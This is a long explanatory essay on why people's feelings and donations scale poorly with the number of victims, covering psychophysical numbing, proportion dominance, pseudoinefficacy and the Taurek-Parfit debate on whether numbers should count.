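Experiments on charity appeals count against the idea that large groups arouse little feeling because people can't picture them. If that idea were right, an appeal that shows one child's face should arouse more feeling than an appeal that shows none. Hart and colleagues compared a photograph of a child with a map and with no image, and found no advantage for the story of one girl. In Majumder and colleagues' large replication, a photograph of one sick child did not increase distress, though the photographs were distorted.

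### Feeling and calculation

*Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) distinguished two ways of valuing something. In valuation by calculation, people consider how much of it there is, so the value they give it rises fairly steadily with the amount. In valuation by feeling, they consult their emotional reaction. One panda and four pandas both bring to mind an appealing animal in danger, so people who rely on feeling react to them in much the same way and value them about equally.

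Hsee and Rottenstreich concluded that value based mainly on feeling is nearly a step function of quantity. It jumps when the number goes from zero to one, then stays almost level. In the power function introduced earlier, feeling pushes the exponent towards zero and calculation towards one. Most judgments presumably mix the two, which would produce psychophysical numbing.

In the best-known experiment from "Music, Pandas, and Muggers", people said what they would donate to save either one panda or four. Some people saw a picture of each panda, and others saw a dot for each. Those who saw dots offered more for four pandas than for one, while those who saw pictures offered about the same for both. The number was equally easy to see either way, so the difference seems to come from the feelings the pictures aroused.

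In the panda experiment, showing every panda made people *less* sensitive to the number. This doesn't fit well with the first explanation, which people often treat as the same as the second. If people respond too little to large numbers because they can't picture large groups, showing every victim should help. Pictures may increase feeling for a cause while making it harder to notice its size.

FORRT lists one replication of *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, by Feldman and Tam in 2021, but it repeated a different experiment from the paper. In that experiment, the value of a reward mattered less to people when the reward was music books, which arouse feeling, than when it was cash. Feldman and Tam found the same pattern, and the effect explained about 1 percent of the variation in people's answers, compared with 2 percent in the original. FORRT records the outcome as "mixed", although the summary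 it quotes reports support for the hypothesis. The basic idea therefore has some independent support, but the effect is small, and an experiment about music books is weak evidence about how people value human lives.

One of the experiments with Rokia only partly fits the theory. Small and colleagues found that people gave her less after answering arithmetic questions, as expected if arithmetic makes people rely less on feeling. But calculation should also make people respond more to the millions described in the statistical appeal, and donations to that appeal did not rise.

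### Holding feelings back

Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed that large groups could arouse strong feelings if people let them. On their account, people who see many victims expect that caring about them will be expensive or distressing. To avoid this, they stop the feeling from developing, and so they do little to help. Dunn and Ashton-James's finding that forecasters expected a larger tragedy to upset them more is consistent with the first step, in which people expect distress.

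Earlier evidence suggested that people sometimes avoid empathy. In a 1994 experiment by Laura Shaw, Daniel Batson and Matthew Todd, people who expected a request for a large commitment chose to hear a less emotional version of the appeal. Cameron and Payne also found that 15 of 22 studies showing compassion fade had asked for a donation, so they suspected that these studies had given participants a motive to hold back their feelings.

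Before running three experiments, they checked whether people see larger groups as more costly to help. On a scale from one to seven, 61 students rated the cost of helping one child from Darfur at 3.3 on average, and the cost of helping eight at 4.5.

In the first experiment, which Hagman and colleagues later repeated, half the participants expected to be asked how much they would donate. They reported less compassion for eight children than the other participants did (p = 0.01), but the two groups did not differ significantly in compassion for one child. The experiment is weaker evidence of compassion fade than later descriptions suggest. Among people who expected the question, the fall in compassion from one child to eight was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). The evidence was clearer that people who did not expect it felt more compassion for eight children than for one (p = 0.05).

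In the second experiment, 60 students spent a minute looking at one, four or eight children and moved a slider to show how upset they felt. A questionnaire then measured how well they could control their emotions. Students with good control were less upset when they saw more children, while the number of children made no significant difference to students with poor control. Among students with good control, feelings for the larger groups stayed low throughout the minute rather than rising and then falling, which suggested to Cameron and Payne that these students had stopped the feelings before they began.

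The third experiment tried to show cause and effect. Cameron and Payne told some of 112 students to stay detached and others to let themselves feel their emotions. Among the detached students, distress rose over the minute for one child but not for eight. Among the students told to feel, it rose for both, but they were still somewhat less upset by eight children than by one (p = 0.10). Distress about eight children was also not significantly lower among the detached students than among the others (p = 0.32), so the causal argument depends mostly on how distress changed during the minute.

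Hagman and colleagues found no sign of the pattern from the first experiment, even with about ten times as many participants. Expecting a request made no difference to how people responded to one child or eight (p = 0.91). They also found a problem with the method, since about 59 percent of the people told nothing said they expected to be asked for money, compared with about 67 percent of those told to expect a question about donations. Pictures of suffering children look like charity appeals, and one item on the original compassion scale even asked whether giving money would be appropriate.

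A defender of Cameron and Payne could therefore say that the replication never created the difference it was meant to test. But Hagman and colleagues also compared people by what they said they had expected. Those who expected to be asked for money reported slightly more compassion, and they too felt more for eight children than for one, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts. This comparison is less reliable than an experiment, because people who expect a request may be more compassionate to begin with.

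The replication also partly tested the claim about emotional control, using a short version of the same questionnaire. How well people controlled their emotions did not significantly change their response to the number of children (p = 0.49), though this analysis seems to include only about 440 of the participants. Nobody in the replication rated their feelings from moment to moment or was told to stay detached, so the replication did not test the third experiment's findings.

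Several of the replication's researchers, including Slovic and Västfjäll, had long favoured the view that emotion has a limited capacity. Their result does not support that view either, because if emotion responds less to groups than to individuals, people should not have felt more for eight children than for one. Hagman and colleagues think the two explanations are compatible and object only to treating anticipated cost as the sole cause.

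### Ranking against remembered death tolls

Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed in 2009 that people have no fixed scale for the value of lives. Someone who hears a death toll recalls other deadly events, from the news or from conversation, and compares the new toll with each of them. Moat, Olivola and colleagues (2016), in *Searching Choices*, give the exact rule. The psychological shock of an event is the share of the remembered tolls that it equals or exceeds:

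shock(x) = number of remembered tolls no larger than x / number of remembered tolls.

Suppose, for example, that one person rarely hears about mass deaths and recalls ten events, with tolls of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20, 60, 300, 3,000 and 200,000. Another person often hears about them and recalls tolls of 2, 10, 50, 200, 500, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000. A toll of 100 is higher than seven of the first person's ten tolls but only three of the second person's, so its shock is 0.7 for the first person and 0.3 for the second.

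| New death toll | Shock, first person | Shock, second person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,010 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8,000,000,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Someone who judges a death toll by ranking it against other tolls may feel more shock when it rises from 10 to 20, but not when it rises from 1,000 to 1,010. Olivola uses the same pair of increases in the British Academy Review (2010) to illustrate how differently people react to ten more deaths. Ranking produces psychophysical numbing because most deadly events kill few people. Small tolls are therefore close together, and even a slight increase passes several of them, while large tolls are so far apart that the same increase may pass none.

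One million deaths and eight billion both exceed every toll on either list, so the rule gives them the same shock. Many people know of an event that killed more than a million, such as the Second World War. If the first person added that war to their list, the shock of a million deaths would fall to 10/11, or about 0.91, and the shock of eight billion would still be 1. The death of everyone alive would then rank only one place above a million deaths. However, the rule treats extinction only as a death toll and ignores the fact that nobody would be left.

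The same rule can explain why saving a given number of lives seems less valuable when more people are in danger. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) had described this effect as psychophysical numbing. For the first person, saving 50 people in a disaster that would have killed 60 lowers the shock from 0.7 to 0.5, while saving 50 in a disaster that would have killed 1,000 leaves it at 0.8.

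Olivola and Sagara checked whether most of the death tolls people hear about and remember are small. They examined natural and industrial disasters from 2003 to 2007, searched a news archive for headlines containing phrases such as "10 people died", and asked people to recall deadly events. Small tolls were far more common than large ones in all three, although large tolls made up a greater share of the headlines than of the disasters.

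They then tested the theory using choices between a certain and an uncertain number of deaths. Suppose someone must choose between ten certain deaths and a coin toss that decides whether nobody or 20 people die. Both options average ten deaths. For the first person in the example, the certain outcome has a shock of 0.5, while the gamble has an average shock of 0.3 (half of 0.6), so the gamble looks better. The more steeply sensitivity declines, the more attractive such gambles should be.

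When Olivola and Sagara changed the death tolls that people saw beforehand, their willingness to gamble changed as the theory predicted. In the researchers' surveys across four countries, sensitivity declined more among respondents in Japan and the United States, where disasters with very high death tolls are less common, than among those in India and Indonesia. The theory predicts this difference too. In the two lists above, going from 100 deaths to 10,000 adds 0.2 to the first person's shock but 0.5 to the second's.

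The first result is stronger, because the second compares four countries that differ in many ways besides their disasters. Both results depend on choices about gambles, and those choices may have another cause. In Västfjäll and colleagues' experiment about a derailed train, many students said they chose the gamble because it offered a chance that no one would die. That chance can appeal to people however they value the difference between large death tolls. Independent tests that measure feelings directly would be more convincing.

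The theory also doesn't specify which events people recall. Someone who hears about an earthquake might compare it with other earthquakes, with all disasters or with wars, and the death toll would seem larger or smaller depending on the comparison. In Smith and colleagues' data, donations to the eight deadliest disasters rose faster than the number of deaths, which fits the theory poorly. But the theory suggests another reason why negative language about COVID-19 declined while deaths were rising. After months of hearing about thousands of deaths, people had more large tolls to compare with each new one.

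*Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* reports experiments in which people who relied on their feelings tended to rank options without registering how far apart they were. If feelings work this way, people may sense that one disaster is worse than another but have little sense of how much worse. The rank theory would then describe how people value things by feeling, although a ranking still responds to quantity more than a step function does.

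### Predictions that separate the explanations

The four explanations make different predictions about how feelings change as the number of victims rises, and about what would alter the pattern.

| Explanation | As the number of victims rises, feeling should | What should alter the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Picturing victims | Weaken once people can't picture them as one unit | Presenting a group as a single unit, such as a family |
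| Valuation by feeling | Stay almost level after the first victim | Encouraging people to calculate |
| Holding feelings back | Fall when people expect helping to be costly | Removing the expected cost |
| Ranking death tolls | Rise more and more slowly, and never fall | Changing the death tolls people have in mind |

Ranking and valuation by feeling can't explain compassion fade, in which people feel less for two children than for one, because a larger toll never ranks lower and the step function in valuation by feeling never drops. If this happens, the other two mechanisms could explain it, but large experiments have mostly failed to find such a fall, so those mechanisms may explain something uncommon. Donations could also fall without any weakening of sympathy, for example because people feel that their contribution makes no difference.

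None of the explanations fully accounts for Hagman and colleagues' result. The ranking explanation allows compassion to rise from one child to eight, but it is a theory about death tolls, and these children were alive. The other explanations could allow for a rise only with extra assumptions, such as that eight photographs are few enough for people to picture each child.

A single experiment could test several of these predictions. Researchers could show people either one large disaster or a list of several, then ask how they feel about a new disaster with either 1,000 or 100,000 deaths. If ranking is the cause, a list of death tolls between 1,000 and 100,000 should make the smaller disaster feel less serious and widen the gap in feeling between the two. If people's feelings are flat because they can't picture either number, the list should make little difference. Researchers could also tell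 half the participants in advance that nobody will ask them for money, which Cameron and Payne deliberately avoided, to see whether expected cost matters too.

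## Why does a small contribution to a huge problem feel pointless?

A small contribution to a huge problem can feel pointless even when it does a lot of good. One reason is proportion dominance: people judge help partly by the share of those in need it saves, and a huge problem makes that share tiny. Another possible reason is that helping feels less good when people think about those they can't help. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga argue in *Pseudoinefficacy* (2015) that this makes people less motivated to help anyone. They call the effect pseudoinefficacy because the help would work just as well as before. The evidence is much stronger for proportion dominance than for pseudoinefficacy.

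### The same lives in a smaller or a larger camp

In the summer of 1994, more than a million Rwandan refugees were in neighbouring Zaire, and many had cholera. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine they were officials in a small country, choosing among several programmes. Two of these would provide clean water to refugees and save 4,500 lives each, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000.

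The students compared each camp separately with a transport programme and a jobs programme at home, on a scale from −6 (strong preference for the programme at home) to 6 (strong preference for the refugees). The average was 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one (p < 0.01). When the researchers later asked for a direct comparison of the two camps, 44 percent said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42 percent had no preference and 14 percent preferred the larger camp.

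In a second experiment, 162 students considered sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The plane would meet 45 percent of the need for clean water in a small camp but only 2 percent in a large one. The researchers left out the 17 percent of students who thought the plane would save more lives in the small camp. The others chose to send it to small camps 93 percent of the time and to large camps 59 percent of the time.

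Students rated the plane's benefit about two points lower (out of eight) in large camps, even when other aid already met 93 percent of the need. Some might have worried that too little water in a large camp would cause riots, or that people would catch the disease again. But both dangers should be greatest where there is almost no other clean water, so they probably don't explain the lower ratings in camps that already had most of the water they needed.

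The plane's reliability influenced students much less than the size of the camp, even though only reliability affected how many people the plane would save. In half the scenarios, the plane had a 60 percent chance of working, which reduced the expected number of lives saved from 1,500 a day to 900. Students rated the benefit at 5.7 for the reliable plane and 5.3 for the unreliable one, compared with 6.5 for small camps and 4.5 for large ones.

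A third experiment shows how much people's answers depend on the question. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 students how many lives a medical treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65 percent set a higher minimum for diseases that killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease with 15,000 deaths a year and 100,000 for one with 290,000. Another 28 percent gave the same minimum for every disease, and their median was 100.

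The same students then ranked three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save. About 60 percent ranked them by that number and only 16 percent by the proportion of deaths prevented. Proportions seem to matter most when people have little else to help them judge whether a number is large.

A study by Slovic and others supports this explanation. People were more willing to support an airport safety measure that would save 98 percent of 150 lives at risk than one that would save 150 lives. Few people know whether 150 lives is a lot for a safety measure to save, but 98 percent is obviously close to the maximum.

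### Choosing to save fewer people

Proportion dominance sometimes persists even when people see the options together. In *Proportion Dominance* (Bartels, 2006), 44 students chose between programmes such as two responses to an anthrax attack. One would save 225 of the 300 people at risk in one city, and the other would save 230 of the 920 at risk in another. In 48 percent of their answers to five such questions, students leaned towards the programme that would save a larger share of people but fewer lives.

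The two programmes differ by only five lives, or about 2 percent, while one saves three times the share that the other does. Even someone who gave proportions only a little weight might choose the first programme, so the result doesn't show that many people would sacrifice a hundred lives for a better percentage.

Many participants seem to have had second thoughts. In another experiment, 70 students made six of these choices and then rated how much each consideration should count on a scale from 0 to 1, giving the number saved an average of 0.74 and the proportion 0.52. Students who had favoured the larger proportion also tended to say that the number should have influenced them more, or the proportion less. Bartels takes this as evidence that, when people think about it, they regard proportion dominance as a mistake. But 0.52 is far from zero, and Bartels and Burnett (2011) point out in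 *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking in Policy Preference* that people did not conclude that only the number of lives matters.

People are less likely to favor saving a higher proportion of a group when doing so means saving fewer lives. Mata (2016), in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, gave 100 students choices such as saving all 10 people in a small burning house or 10 of the 100 people in a large one. On average, they chose the option with the higher proportion 62 percent of the time. For the half of the students who could save 11 people in the large house instead of 10, the figure dropped to 35 percent.

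Students who gave up the extra life tended to answer faster and to make more errors in a separate task about the odds of drawing a winning ball. Mata found no such relationship among students who did not have to give up a life. Hasty thinking may therefore explain why some people save fewer lives, but it doesn't seem to explain why people prefer a complete rescue when both options save the same number.

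Bartels and Burnett suggest that people give more weight to proportions when they see those at risk as a group. They showed 30 students animations in which figures representing the people or animals at risk moved onto the screen either together or separately. The final pictures were identical. On a scale from 0 (strong preference for the larger number) to 1 (strong preference for the larger proportion), students who saw the figures move together averaged 0.56 and the others averaged 0.34 (p < 0.05).

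This experiment is small, but it might explain an apparent conflict with the Swedish experiment, where people gave more to eight children when the appeal described them as a family. A gift to the family could help all eight. When a gift can reach only a few members of a group, thinking of the group as a unit may instead draw attention to how much of the group gets no help.

A high percentage can also hide a serious problem. In 1993, many people in Milwaukee fell ill from *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite in the city's water, although treatment was removing about 99 percent of it. The next year the city allocated $89 million to improvements that included raising the removal rate to 99.999 percent. Bartels presents this as a large sum for a small absolute improvement. But the remaining 1 percent had made people ill, and the city was trying to make it a thousand times smaller.

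### How pseudoinefficacy is supposed to work

In the refugee experiments, people in the larger camp were at least part of the problem that the plane was meant to address. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga wanted to know whether people still matter to a donor's decision when the donor can do nothing for them. They propose the following sequence:

1. A donor can help one child but learns about others whom the donation can't reach.
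2. Thinking about the other children makes the donor feel bad.
3. This feeling mixes with the warm glow the donor expects from helping, and the warm glow weakens.
4. Since people help partly for the warm glow, the donor becomes less willing to help the child.

The idea that feelings mix draws on experiments about consumer goods. In one, some people saw only a small, intact set of dinnerware, while others saw only a larger set with all the same pieces, several more intact ones and some broken ones. People offered more for the small set. The broken pieces did not reduce the value of the intact ones, but they seem to have lowered people's overall impression. When people saw both sets, they offered more for the larger one.

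Each step of the argument needs evidence. Most of the experiments measured warm glow, the third step, and only one experiment in the 2015 article measured donations.

### Testing it with one child and several others

In the donation experiment, 94 students in Gothenburg each received 70 crowns and an appeal from Save the Children. Some read about one child, either Rokia or Moussa, and others read about both but learned that their money would go to only one of them. Those who read about one child offered an average of 26.5 crowns, and those who read about both offered 20.2 (p ≈ 0.04). Students also felt better about giving to the single child.

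There are two other possible explanations. The appeal with two children didn't specify which child would receive the money, and Small and Loewenstein had found that people give less when the recipient hasn't been chosen yet. Students may also have doubted that their gift would achieve much. They rated the chance of making a real difference at 2.4 out of 5 when the money would go to a single child and 2.1 when it would go to one of two. Västfjäll and colleagues note that this difference was not significant (p = 0.08), but it was 0.36 standard deviations, nearly as large as the 0.44 difference in donations.

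They dealt with the problem of the unknown recipient in a second experiment, with 104 students. Everyone could help one child. For some, this was a girl called Nayani, shown alone. Others saw seven children, and either learned that Nayani was the one they could help or did not learn which child it was. The average ratings, from 0 to 7, were:

| Feeling | Nayani alone | One of seven, unspecified | Nayani, with six others beyond help |
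|---|---|---|---|
| Warm glow | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Positive feelings | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Compassion | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

All three ratings were significantly lower when Nayani appeared with six children who couldn't be helped than when she appeared alone. Uncertainty about the recipient can't explain this, because both groups knew they would be helping Nayani. However, the researchers had faded the pictures of the other six to black and white, which may have affected people's responses.

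The third experiment used ordinary pictures and a much larger sample of 543 Americans. Each person first saw one combination of children they could help and children they couldn't, and rated the warm glow they would expect on a scale from 0 to 100. They then rated the other combinations.

| Children helped | Children beyond help | Average from people's first ratings | Average across all ratings |
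|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 54.9 | 53.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 47.1 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 60.4 | 51.4 |

When people rated every combination, warm glow clearly declined as the number of children who could not be helped increased. With six such children, it was about eight points lower, or a quarter of a standard deviation.

The first ratings are less convincing. Västfjäll and colleagues report that the averages of 54.9, 50.8 and 47.1 all differ significantly, but their published standard deviations don't support this. The difference between 54.9 and 50.8 is about one standard error, and the difference between 54.9 and 47.1 is not significant either (p ≈ 0.07). Among people who could help two children, warm glow was slightly higher when there was a third they couldn't help. Much of the evidence therefore comes from people who saw several versions and may have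 guessed that their ratings were supposed to change.

The fourth pair of experiments has the same weakness. In a classroom study of 143 students and a laboratory study of 48, everyone rated four situations in the same order. In the first three, they could help six children, then two, then one, while one other child was beyond help. In the fourth, there was only one child, whom they could help. Warm glow declined over the first three situations, then rose to its highest level in the fourth. Students expected to feel better about helping the only child in need than about helping six children out of seven.

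Västfjäll and colleagues see this as a sign that the effect is robust, since students had just rated helping one child and could have given the same answer again. But removing the unhelped child at the end also made the change very noticeable. In the third experiment, people who saw only one situation expected more warm glow from helping two of three children (60.4) than from helping one child alone (54.9), although the difference wasn't significant.

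### Shapes, sharks and the cause of the feeling

To test whether six extra pictures weaken warm glow simply by distracting people, Västfjäll and colleagues surveyed 148 students online and showed some of them six neutral shapes instead of the six other children. Warm glow was lower when the single child appeared with the six other children than when the child appeared alone (p ≈ 0.02), but adding the shapes made no significant difference. The worse people felt when they looked at the other children, the less warm glow they expected (r = 0.32).

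In another survey, of 104 students, some saw six unpleasant pictures unrelated to the child in need, including one of a shark. These pictures significantly lowered warm glow (p ≈ 0.03), as did seeing six children who could not be helped (p ≈ 0.04). Participants found the pictures and the children about equally unpleasant, with average ratings of −0.53 and −0.54 on a scale from −2 to 2.

This is the best evidence for the emotional part of the theory, because a picture of a shark gives no information about how much good a donation would do. It also suggests that helplessness plays a smaller part in the effect than the name implies. If any unpleasant picture weakens warm glow, people may just be in a worse mood, without feeling ineffective. Participants in the two surveys weren't asked to donate, so it is unclear whether anyone would have given less.

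The small samples are another concern. The main comparisons in the donation experiment and the two surveys were all barely significant, with p-values between about 0.02 and 0.04. If the true differences were as large as those observed, each test would have had only about a 50 to 65 percent chance of reaching significance, so it would take some luck for all of them to do so. A large independent replication with real donations would be much more informative than further small studies of warm glow.

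### Some people become more motivated

*Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2014), an earlier manuscript, describes two experiments that the 2015 article leaves out. In pilot work, some people who saw children they couldn't help reported a strong warm glow and gave generously. The researchers therefore showed 662 students one child they could help and six they couldn't, and asked the students how seeing the other six had affected them.

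| How students said the six children affected them | Students | Warm glow (0–100) | Hypothetical donation (out of $25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made them less motivated to help | 203 | 60.0 | $9.45 |
| Neither | 269 | 66.0 | $10.81 |
| Made them feel bad and want to help | 190 | 72.2 | $14.24 |

Nearly as many students said the other children had motivated them as said the opposite. If both reactions are common, they could largely cancel out in total donations. But every student saw the six children, so the experiment can't show that the children caused either reaction. Generous people may be more likely to describe themselves as motivated, and students who had just offered $2 may have used their answer to justify the small offer.

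In his 2013 master's thesis, Marcus Mayorga looked for differences between the two kinds of people. Those who said they had lost motivation scored higher on neuroticism and reported more difficulty controlling negative emotions. This is almost the reverse of Cameron and Payne's account, in which people who are good at controlling their emotions feel less for large groups. Both could be right if some people avoid distress by shutting off their feelings and others are too upset to act.

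The second of these experiments tested a remedy. The researchers told some of 353 Americans that other donors had already helped the six remaining children, and told the rest that nobody could help them. People then said how much they would give, up to $50, and the researchers paid a random sample of these pledges to Save the Children. Those who reported losing motivation offered $13 on average when told that nobody could help the six, and over $20 when told that other donors had. Those who reported feeling motivated offered about $26 when told that nobody could help the six, and slightly less when told that other donors had.

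The remedy seems to have worked for the people who needed it, but there were only 51 of them across both versions. The researchers also grouped people by their answers, which may have depended on the version they saw, so the groups might not be comparable. Average donations across all participants did not differ significantly between the versions. Charities could use this remedy honestly only when someone really has helped the others.

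Västfjäll and colleagues also suggest remedies they did not test. Charities could leave out the size of the wider problem, unlike one that printed "3 million in need" above a picture of a starving child. They could remind donors that their sadness comes from the children they can't help, not from the one they can. Or they could adapt Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond by adding a second child who is drowning too far away to reach. Few people would think the second child gave them less reason to save the one nearby.

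### Three reasons an action can feel pointless

Pseudoinefficacy is easy to confuse with a correct belief that one's action will change little, or with an expectation that others will act. All three can lead someone to do nothing.

| Why the action feels pointless | Is the person mistaken? | What might persuade them to act |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking of those beyond help has weakened the warm glow | Yes, if they conclude that helping does less good | Attention to the people they can help |
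| They believe the action will change little | Not if its effect really is small | A more effective action, or a better estimate of its effect |
| They expect others to act | Not if others will do enough without them | Evidence that others won't |

Proportion dominance makes it harder to judge whether an action really would change little, because an action can have a tiny effect on a problem as a whole and a large effect in absolute terms. Suppose that something a person does would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

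reduction in probability × number of people = (1 / 1,000,000,000) × 8,000,000,000 = 8.

If the original chance of extinction was 10 percent, it is now 9.9999999 percent. Few people would notice the difference, but on this calculation the action is worth as much as rescuing eight people. The water plane's 1,500 lives a day would equal lowering the chance of extinction by about one in five million.

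The eight lives are an average. The action has a one in a billion chance of saving everyone and will otherwise save nobody, so a person who says "this will almost certainly make no difference" is right. But that doesn't mean the action has no value. People may reasonably doubt whether expected lives are a good guide when the probabilities are so small, but that is a different objection from saying the contribution is too small a share of the problem.

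A more practical objection is that nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion change in the risk. If the true figure is one in a trillion, the expected number of lives saved falls from eight to 0.008. The action might even increase the danger. Someone who sees no reason to believe they can affect the risk isn't showing bias, and reminding them that eight billion lives are at stake gives them no new information about their own influence.

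The expected benefit also depends on what others would do. If there is a 90 percent chance that someone else would take the same action anyway, the expected benefit falls from eight lives to 0.8. Relying on others can therefore be reasonable, although it fails if everyone does it. In the experiment where donors had already helped the other six children, nobody had yet helped the child in the appeal, so the experiment didn't test this kind of reliance.

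Researchers could separate the three explanations by telling participants exactly how many people an action would save and that nobody else will take it, then varying only the number of people who can't be helped. If participants still became less willing to act as that number grew, neither doubt about the action's effect nor reliance on others could easily explain it.

### From children in need to global threats

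In a 2014 manuscript, Västfjäll and colleagues apply pseudoinefficacy to the war in Syria. They quote an official close to President Obama who defended inaction by saying "We [the United States] can't fix Syria", and reply that the United States could still have protected millions of people there. The official's remark does treat a partial solution as no solution. But they offer no evidence that sadness about the people who couldn't be helped influenced the decision, and they acknowledge that intervening would have carried military and political risks.

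Any link between these experiments and extinction is only inferred. Pseudoinefficacy requires some people the donor can help and others the donor can't. Preventing extinction would save everyone, so no unhelped group would remain to feel sad about. People might react to the remaining risk as they do to children they can't help, but none of these experiments tested that.

Proportion dominance applies more directly, though its effect would depend on how people think about the action. Preventing extinction saves 100 percent of those at risk, which should make it unusually attractive, but lowering the probability from 10 percent to 9.9999999 percent sounds like almost nothing. A government considering a major programme might think about preventing extinction, while an individual considering a donation might think about the tiny change in probability, even if the donation would help fund the programme.

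Climate change fits the experiments somewhat better, because a partial reduction in warming can still prevent some of the harm. But a household that cuts its emissions removes only a tiny share of the world's total. Its members may feel discouraged by the damage they can't prevent, believe their reduction is too small to matter, or expect governments to deal with the problem. The same reasons could apply to someone who worries that AI could cause human extinction but does nothing about it. We can't tell from inaction alone which reason applies, and only the first, discouragement, would be pseudoinefficacy.

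## Is it an error to feel no worse about a million deaths than about a thousand?

On most views, it isn't an error merely to feel no worse about a million deaths than about a thousand. It is harder to defend believing that a million deaths matter no more than a thousand, or a government doing no more to prevent them. How strongly people feel, how much they value lives and what they do each need to be judged by a separate standard.

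A mother whose child dies usually grieves far more than she would over an earthquake that killed a thousand strangers. Few people would call her grief mistaken, and she needn't believe that her child's life was worth more than a thousand others. People's actions can also differ from both their feelings and their judgments about what is worse. An official may feel equally sad about two disasters, judge one to be far worse, and send help to the other because it can arrive there in time.

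Feeling no worse about a million deaths than about a thousand is an error only if feelings should be proportionate to what is at stake, or if the feeling determines what a person does. Either way, calling it an error assumes that a million deaths are worse than a thousand, and at least one philosopher doubted that.

### Losses that don't add up

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) considered an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. Six people will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, while the other five need a fifth of it each. Most people think it obvious that the five should get the drug. Taurek would flip a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

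Taurek first supposes that David owns the drug, and argues that David may keep it without wronging anyone. If someone tells David that five deaths would be worse than one, he can ask "Worse for whom?" It would be worse for each of the five if they died, and worse for David if he did. Taurek finds no other sense of "worse" that David would have to accept. He then argues that if David may save himself, someone else who owned the drug may save David, so nobody has a general duty to save the five.

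Taurek's argument rests on the view that deaths matter because of what each person loses. When five people die, each loses one life and nobody loses five. Similarly, many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone. In a fire, he would rescue five valuable objects rather than one, because together they are worth five times as much to him. He thought that people who count victims treat them like those objects.

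He also suspected that some people react to fifty individuals in pain as though one person were suffering fifty times as intensely, which is the opposite of numbing. But his view doesn't justify numbness, because he says he empathises with each of the six. Someone who felt that way about each of a million victims would have a million separate griefs, while a numb person has hardly any.

### Why more people might count for more

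Parfit (1978) replied in *Innumerate Ethics* that David may save himself because the life is his own. Philosophers call such a permission agent-relative because it depends on who is acting. A stranger holding the drug would lose nothing by giving it to the five, so David's permission doesn't extend to the stranger. Parfit tested Taurek's argument with a choice between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. Many people think someone may keep their own arm rather than save a stranger's life. On Taurek's reasoning, a third person with nothing to lose may also save the one stranger's arm rather than the other's life. Taurek accepted this conclusion, but Parfit took it as a reason to reject the argument.

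Parfit argued that suffering can add up, starting with the case of a single life. A person might reasonably decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse than one migraine because she would suffer more in total, even though she would never feel all fifty at once. If fifty people have one such headache each, there is about as much suffering. The writer C. S. Lewis had denied that suffering adds up across people, arguing that when two people have toothache, nobody feels twice the pain. Parfit asked why Lewis didn't also require the pain to be felt at a single moment. Under that requirement, the greatest possible sum of suffering could be something nobody minds, because people might not mind even an intense pain if it were short enough.

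Taurek presented the coin toss as a way to show equal concern. Parfit thought equal concern led to the opposite conclusion: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

This doesn't quite show that value rises in strict proportion to the number of lives, since each additional life could add less value than the one before. The argument for proportion is that the value of one life shouldn't depend on how many others are in danger.

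On the square-root curve used earlier as an illustration, a disaster that kills a million people counts for 1,000, and one that kills a thousand counts for about 31.6. A thousand separate disasters with a thousand deaths each would count for about 31,600, so a million deaths would be almost 32 times as bad if they happened in those separate disasters as in a single one. It is hard to see why dividing the deaths among separate events should make such a difference.

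### A thousand people or a million

Suppose volcanoes threaten two islands, one with a thousand people and the other with a million, and a rescue fleet can reach only one island in time.

| Rule | Chance of rescue on the small island | Chance of rescue on the large island | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the large island | 0% | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | 500,500 |

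Flipping the coin gives everyone on the small island an even chance, but on average 499,500 more people die than if the large island is saved. Taurek would say that no one on the large island stands to lose more than anyone on the small one. Parfit saw some merit in giving everyone a chance, but thought the extra lives outweighed it. The people on the small island are unlucky to be in the smaller group, but the coin can save them only by leaving the people on the large island to die.

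Tossing a coin to decide which group to save, instead of saving the larger one, loses more lives on average when the difference in size between the groups is greater. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* gives the example of a million people against a million and one, where tossing a coin may be right even though numbers count. The toss saves half a life fewer on average, but it gives the smaller group of a million people a chance they would not otherwise have. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, holds that numbers are always relevant and sometimes decisive. Sanders applies Taurek's principle to a choice between one person and ten billion, where it still implies tossing a coin.

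Taurek's view also has trouble with overlapping groups, which he mentions in a footnote and leaves aside. Suppose a rescuer could save Ann alone, both Ann and Bob, or Carl. Taurek would presumably flip a coin between Ann and Carl, and also between the pair and Carl. If flipping a coin means that the outcomes are equally good, then saving Ann alone is as good as saving Ann and Bob. But saving Bob as well would leave nobody worse off, and he would live. Taurek could reply that he flips the coin because he can't rank the outcomes, not because he thinks them equal. Cohen (2014) nevertheless argues in *Don’t Count on Taurek* that the position leads to inconsistent choices, which is a good reason to reject it.

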